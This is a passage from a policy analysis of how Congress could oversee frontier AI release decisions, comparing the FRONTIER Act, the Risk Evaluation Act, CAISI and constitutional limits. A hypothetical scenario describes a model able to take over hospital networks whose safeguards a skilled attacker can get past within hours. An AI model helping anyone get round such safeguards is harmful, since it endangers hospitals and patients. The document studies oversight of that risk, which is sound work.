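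Congress broke up the commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee, after dividing its legislative work among several other committees. That gave critics of nuclear power other places to take their evidence. The joint committee's exclusive control had made it powerful but left nobody else in Congress well placed to challenge its judgement.

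An AI committee could rely less on a government agency for information than Congress could for nuclear energy in 1946. The government owned the nuclear programme then, so requiring one agency to report to Congress covered nearly all the evidence. The same requirement today would cover government tests of GPT-6 Astra, but it would cover OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra only if the company had shared them with officials.

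### The intelligence and China committees

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations exposed abuses by the CIA and FBI. Both committees can issue subpoenas and write bills. The Senate committee reserves seats for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. An AI committee could similarly reserve seats for members of the Commerce, Banking and Intelligence committees, which would help with coordination and give their chairs less reason to resist it.

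The intelligence committees got their right to information in stages. In 1976 the Senate could only declare that agencies should keep its committee fully and currently informed, because a resolution of one chamber doesn't bind the executive. Congress made this a legal duty in 1980. Even then, members could not always act on what they learned. Senator Ron Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk but could only hint at it publicly until Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013.

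The House select committee on China, created in 2023, cannot send bills to the floor, but its leaders wrote the 2024 bill that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0, and it became law the following month as part of a larger package. The China committee can also issue subpoenas, and it took part in the Nvidia interviews.

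| Body | Subpoenas | Sends bills to the floor | Executive's legal duty to keep it informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Insight Forums | No | No | None |
| House AI task force | No | No | None |
| House China committee | Yes | No | None specific to it |
| Intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Since 1980 |
| Atomic energy committee | Yes | Yes | From its creation |

### Powers that would make a difference

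A panel that investigates release decisions first needs subpoena power. Without it, a developer can decline an invitation, as Altman did in September, and the panel must ask another committee to compel attendance. The chair should be able to issue a subpoena alone or with the senior minority member's consent. Requiring agreement from the chairs of existing committees would give each of them a veto.

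The panel also needs its own technical staff, with security clearances and the right to read other committees' evidence. Otherwise it would add another set of hearings but couldn't compare CAISI's tests, the NSA's benchmarking and the developer's results. It should publish transcripts, with dangerous details removed, so that members can later hold witnesses to their answers.

A right to be kept informed would be the most useful addition, because the panel could then start work before a release decision became public. But creating that right would require a law, which Trump could veto. Until Congress passed one, the House or Senate could use the resolution creating the panel to ask officials to keep it informed, as the Senate did when it created its intelligence committee in 1976, and use subpoenas when officials refused. The law should also require developers to notify the panel of serious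 incidents and major disagreements over test results.

The power to send bills to the floor is less important than subpoena power. The China committee influenced a major law without it, and existing chairs would fight hardest to keep it from a new panel. The atomic committee used it effectively after the Detroit dispute, but several committees can already take up AI bills. If Schumer or Jeffries has to bargain with the chairs, he should give up this power before he gives up subpoenas.

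To reduce the risk of capture, the panel should share its jurisdiction with existing committees and limit how long members serve. Gallego wants his committee to study how the United States can create safeguards and remain the leader in AI. Both are reasonable goals for Congress, but a panel responsible for American leadership would have a reason to scrutinize a model less strictly if it put the country ahead. Congress could leave promoting American leadership to the Commerce and Science committees and have the new panel examine only whether developers and officials had good grounds for their decisions.

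## What new review bodies have been proposed, and how would they answer to Congress?

A congressional committee can investigate a release decision, but it cannot order a developer to withhold a model. Several bills would give that power to the executive branch, or at least let officials require tests. Some would also create a review body to examine release decisions or the evidence behind them. None had become law by 4 December 2026, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

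### What exists without a new law

No statute establishes CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, so a commerce secretary could change its work, and perhaps close it, without a vote in Congress. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain spends £66 million a year on UK AISI.

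Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI in law and provide $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the extra work would cost. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI could use more money, mainly to recruit testers who can earn far more in industry. Both parties and the White House therefore want a larger CAISI, which makes this the easiest of the proposals to pass. But if access remained voluntary, a larger CAISI still could not stop a release or require a company to let it see a model.

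The White House accord of 29 September relies on outside auditors, whom the six signatories agreed to appoint by the end of the year. No law requires the companies to keep their promises, show their auditors any particular document or send the findings to Congress. A committee could still ask for the first audit reports in 2027, and subpoena them if the companies refused.

Private organisations such as METR and Irregular already test models under contracts with developers. Besides testing models, an auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety rules and whether those rules were good enough. The most detailed federal bill would require such audits of the largest companies, whereas some California legislators proposed voluntary certification.

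### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places greater duties on larger developers.

Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report when releasing it, including the results of its own risk assessments, and tell the government about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether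 they had followed it.

The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the government. The auditor could see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. OpenAI, by contrast, reviewed and approved METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it.

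The auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An engineer can estimate the chance of such an incident, but deciding how much benefit would justify the risk is a political judgement, and under the bill a private firm would make it first.

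A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the auditors, write the detailed rules and receive the reports. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so the Senate would hold no confirmation hearing and could not demand documents or promises in return for a vote.

Only the commerce secretary could stop a model. After making a preliminary determination that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding with reasons. The secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

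### What Congress would and would not hear

The secretary would have three days to send a copy of each emergency order, with the reasons and any technical assessment, to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Judiciary Committee of each chamber. No one had a comparable duty to Congress when Commerce restricted Fable 5. The duty would matter most for provisional orders, because the secretary would have to publish only final ones. Commerce could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, more than twice as long as the Fable controls lasted, without publishing its reasons, but it would have to give them to the committees.

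The bill does less to keep Congress informed when the secretary decides not to act. An auditor who thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. If the secretary then let the release go ahead, the bill would not require anyone to tell Congress. An administration could ignore every warning and still send Congress complete reports, because the reports would cover only the use of the emergency power. A short amendment requiring Commerce to forward each warning to the committees would close this gap.

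Congress would also learn little about incidents. From January 2028, the under secretary would send it a yearly summary without company names. The unredacted audit reports would go to the under secretary and the attorney general on request. The bill exempts these reports from public-records requests, but the exemption does not bind Congress. A committee could therefore still demand a report, but it would first have to know which one to ask for. The House Science Committee and the two Intelligence Committees oversee the government's own testers, but they would not automatically receive the emergency orders.

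The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other restriction imposed on those grounds. The provision looks like a response to events such as the Fable suspension, but it might not have prevented that suspension. Commerce could argue that the provision did not apply because the department was controlling an export, or because the danger fell short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The provision would do even less about a phone call like Lutnick's to OpenAI before the GPT-5.6 launch, because a company that agrees to a request does not go to court over it.

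### How the bill changed

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a CAISI established by law inside the Commerce Department, under a director appointed by the commerce secretary. The draft would set aside $300 million for CAISI, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and covers workforce training, education and the sharing of cyber-threat information.

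The July bill kept the audits and incident reports but left out CAISI and the money. It creates the under secretary's post in a one-sentence definition and does not describe an office, a staff or a budget. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the register. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the result would be "an unprepared, underpowered office". The worry is fair, because the under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and would then have to judge whether each auditor's methods were good enough. Doing that well takes the kind of staff that CAISI already finds hard to recruit.

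In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the changes but objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill would let anyone confidentially report a safety incident. But an employee who knew that her company had misled its auditor would have no incident to report, and the bill would not protect her from being fired.

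On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version. It would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which may address part of the criticism, and would leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the office would have its own budget or whether Congress would receive more information.

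### The other proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would instead create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience of classified computing. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over whatever officials asked for, including code, training data and the model's weights. Releasing a model without doing so would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would use what it learned to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

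Putting the testers in the Energy Department would separate them from the Commerce Department, which controls exports and promotes American technology companies. It would also duplicate some of CAISI's work and put copies of valuable model weights on government computers, where foreign intelligence services would try to steal them.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Risk Evaluation Act | CAISI today | White House accord |
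|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Commerce Department, with licensed private auditors | Energy Department | Commerce Department | Inside six companies, with outside auditors |
| Who appoints its head | The commerce secretary | The president appoints the energy secretary, with Senate consent | Commerce officials | No single head |
| Evidence it may demand | Incident reports, and full audit records of the largest developers | Code, data, weights and other material | None; developers volunteer it | None; companies agree to supply it |
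| Can it stop a release? | Yes, the secretary can in an emergency | Only if the developer refuses to take part | No | No |
| Funding | Fees for the register; no appropriation | The department's budget | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | No public money announced |
| What Congress must hear | Emergency orders within three days; yearly incident totals | A plan for permanent oversight | No duty to send test results | No legal duty |

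Other members have less developed plans. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has been discussing a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January. Their agreement could help a bill get the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, but its value for oversight would depend on details they have not settled. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, wants a separate federal agency for AI. Unlike the Commerce Department, a new agency would have no duty to promote industry, but it would take longer to set up.

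The narrower AI Incident Reporting Act would provide for Congress to be notified of incidents. Combined with the FRONTIER Act, such a duty could give committees prompt warnings to follow up instead of a yearly anonymous total. Another bipartisan bill, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

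In the previous Congress, a group of senators also proposed putting the reviewer in the Commerce Department. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. The bill was referred to the Commerce Committee and never became law.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress cannot simply keep the final decision on a release for itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered an immigration law that allowed either chamber to overrule the attorney general's decision to let a person stay in the country. The House had used that power against Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. So a law could not let the Senate alone, or a single committee,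 cancel an emergency order or block a model's release.

Congress could overturn an emergency order by passing a joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution, which makes it a weak check on the president's own officials. Congress gets advance notice of large arms sales and can reject them in the same way. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

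An expiry date works better, because the official has to act to keep the restriction in place. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day limits work this way. Congress could go further and cap every restriction at, say, six months unless a new law extends it. The president would then need Congress's votes to continue a restriction, instead of Congress needing the president's signature on a joint resolution to intervene.

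*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits what Congress's own agencies may do. A budget law had let the comptroller general, who heads GAO, determine spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. Because Congress could remove the comptroller general, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not hold power to execute the law. GAO or a revived congressional technology office could therefore study a model and publish a critical report, but it could not license the model or order its withdrawal. The FRONTIER Act stays within this limit by asking GAO only for a yearly report on the market for auditors, covering whether supply meets demand, how independent auditors are of the AI industry, and how Congress or officials could protect that independence. Members of Congress cannot avoid the limit by joining the reviewing body themselves. In 1991 the Court struck down a board of members of Congress that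 could veto decisions about Washington's airports.

From 1935, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit presidential control of a regulator by creating a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Court ended that protection in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose from Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. The president could now probably dismiss the head of a separate AI agency as easily as an official in the Commerce Department. Supporters of a new agency can still argue that it would have a clearer mission.

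Congress has other ways to make interference more visible. It can require Senate confirmation and technical qualifications for the body's head, written findings, and notice to committees whenever the president removes the head. Presidents don't always give such notice. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments, without giving the notice the law required.

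Private auditors offer some protection because the president does not employ them and cannot fire their staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, the president's officials could revoke an auditor's licence, but only after making specific findings, such as that the auditor had lost its independence from the industry or that its methods were obsolete. A court could probably review such a decision. The protection would be stronger if Congress were notified whenever an auditor lost its licence.

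### One model under three systems

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on 1 June 2029. On 1 May its testers find that the model can take over a typical hospital's network. The safeguards block requests to do this, but a skilled attacker can get past them in a few hours. The company believes it can improve the safeguards after launch.

Under the voluntary system, the developer decides whether to give the government access. If it grants access on 2 May, officials have up to 30 days, ending on launch day. The NSA may determine that the June 2026 order covers the model, and CAISI may find the same weakness in the safeguards. Both can urge the company to wait. If it declines, the order gives them no power to stop it, so officials have to rely on pressure or a disputed use of export controls. Congress may not learn of the disagreement, or may learn of it from a newspaper.

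**The FRONTIER Act.** The licensed auditor already works with the company and can read the test record. On 5 May, it concludes that the risk is both catastrophic and imminent.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 May | Deadline for the auditor to warn the commerce secretary |
| 15 May | After giving the company a chance to fix the problem, the secretary issues a provisional order |
| 18 May | Deadline for the four committees to receive the order and its basis |
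| 25 May | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 24 June | Latest date for the secretary's decision, if the company asked on the last day |
| 29 June | The order expires unless a final order has replaced it |

If the secretary issues a final order on 26 June, it lasts until 24 September. The company can then challenge it in the federal trial court in Washington. It can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

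The outcome depends almost entirely on the auditor's conclusion on 5 May and the secretary's response. The company's lawyers would argue that a risk cannot be imminent when no attacker has the model yet. If the auditor agreed and called the weakness serious but not imminent, it would recommend improvements in an ordinary report. The company would have 14 days to describe its plans and could release the model on 1 June as intended. A redacted version would become public within 30 days, but nobody would have to alert Congress. The result would be the same if the auditor gave the warning and the secretary ignored it.

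Under the **Risk Evaluation Act**, the developer would have to give the Energy Department the model and any records it asks for. If the developer refused, a release on 1 June would be illegal. The minimum penalty would be $365 million over a year, which a company with many billions in revenue might decide to pay. If the developer cooperated, government scientists could examine the model themselves instead of relying on the company's auditor. But the bill sets no standard the model must pass, so even if officials confirmed that it could take over hospital networks, they would need another law or the company's agreement to keep it off the market. Their finding might shape the department's advice to Congress on permanent rules, long after this launch.

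In this example, the Energy Department would produce the best evidence, and the commerce secretary would have the clearest power to act. A combined law could let government scientists test the model and require the secretary to respond to their findings in writing, with a copy to Congress. The secretary could decide to do nothing, but would have to give reasons.

### Delay

Opponents of mandatory review say it would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. They used the same argument to weaken the June order. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, called the cut from 90 days of government access to 30 "a game changer" because companies could comply without postponing their launches.

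The objection has little force against the FRONTIER Act, because a developer would not need permission to release a model. It would publish a report at launch and work with its auditor all year. Only an emergency order would hold a model back, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. The objection would be stronger against a true licensing system, which would require approval before each new model's release.

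The bill could also be too slow to help. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the rules for auditors would be due in late August. The largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable auditor got its licence, so some audits might not begin until the autumn of 2028 or later. But the emergency power would apply from the day the bill became law, so for more than a year the secretary could suspend models without any auditor's evidence. Congress could reduce this problem by letting CAISI do the first assessments.

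### Capture by the industry

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require an auditor to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, disclose where its money comes from and report directly to the government. An auditor could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing, among the bill's supporters.

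These protections would help, but only a handful of companies would be large enough to need a licensed auditor, and an auditor that lost one of them might lose much of its income. The bill would also shield auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, which would remove another reason to be strict. The sponsors could reply that few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the under secretary to assign the auditors.

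Developers could also influence the rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week that Obernolte and Trahan released their draft and Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Legislators need some of what a company knows about its models, so its participation is not evidence of capture. But some provisions deserve suspicion. The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but could not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

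### Political abuse

An administration could use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked or help a competitor. Under the July text, the commerce secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule her. A provisional order would need no technical assessment, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds until the final order. A secretary acting in bad faith could therefore delay a company's launch by several weeks.

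The bill's supporters can fairly answer that officials already did something similar in June 2026, by private letter and without publishing their reasons. Under the bill, the company would see the evidence, get a hearing and know when the order would end, and the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. These protections improve on the present system, but they would not help a company that the 45-day delay itself would harm. Requiring career staff to write a short technical assessment within a week of every provisional order, with a copy to the committees, would make a false emergency harder to sustain.

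The present arrangement also leaves room for favouritism. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks which models the unpublished federal framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework does stop such sharing, UK AISI, the most useful source of a second opinion outside the US government, could lose access to the models.

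### State laws

Preemption of state law is the hardest political question in these bills. Industry groups want one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers preempting state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the effect of preempting a few laws on frontier models.

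The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace all three state frontier laws. In a letter on 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge other state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

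The FRONTIER Act's July text would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. This ban had no end date. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of law the ban targeted. The bill would replace working state laws with a federal office that did not yet exist. State attorneys general could still sue developers and request the federal reports, but state legislatures could no longer require more of developers in these areas.

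Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum, which lawyers call floor preemption. A state could keep or pass a law that protected people better than the federal one. Someone would have to decide which laws qualify. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law might combine a shorter deadline with a narrower definition of an incident. Companies would probably take such cases to court. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by listing the existing state laws that survive.

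A floor would also remove the main reason industry and many Republicans have to support the bill. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and its officials had already helped stop a Republican's frontier AI bill in Utah. Defenders of state AI laws also have strong support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The sponsors will need a version that can win some Republican votes and Trump's signature without losing the Democrats who will control both chambers.
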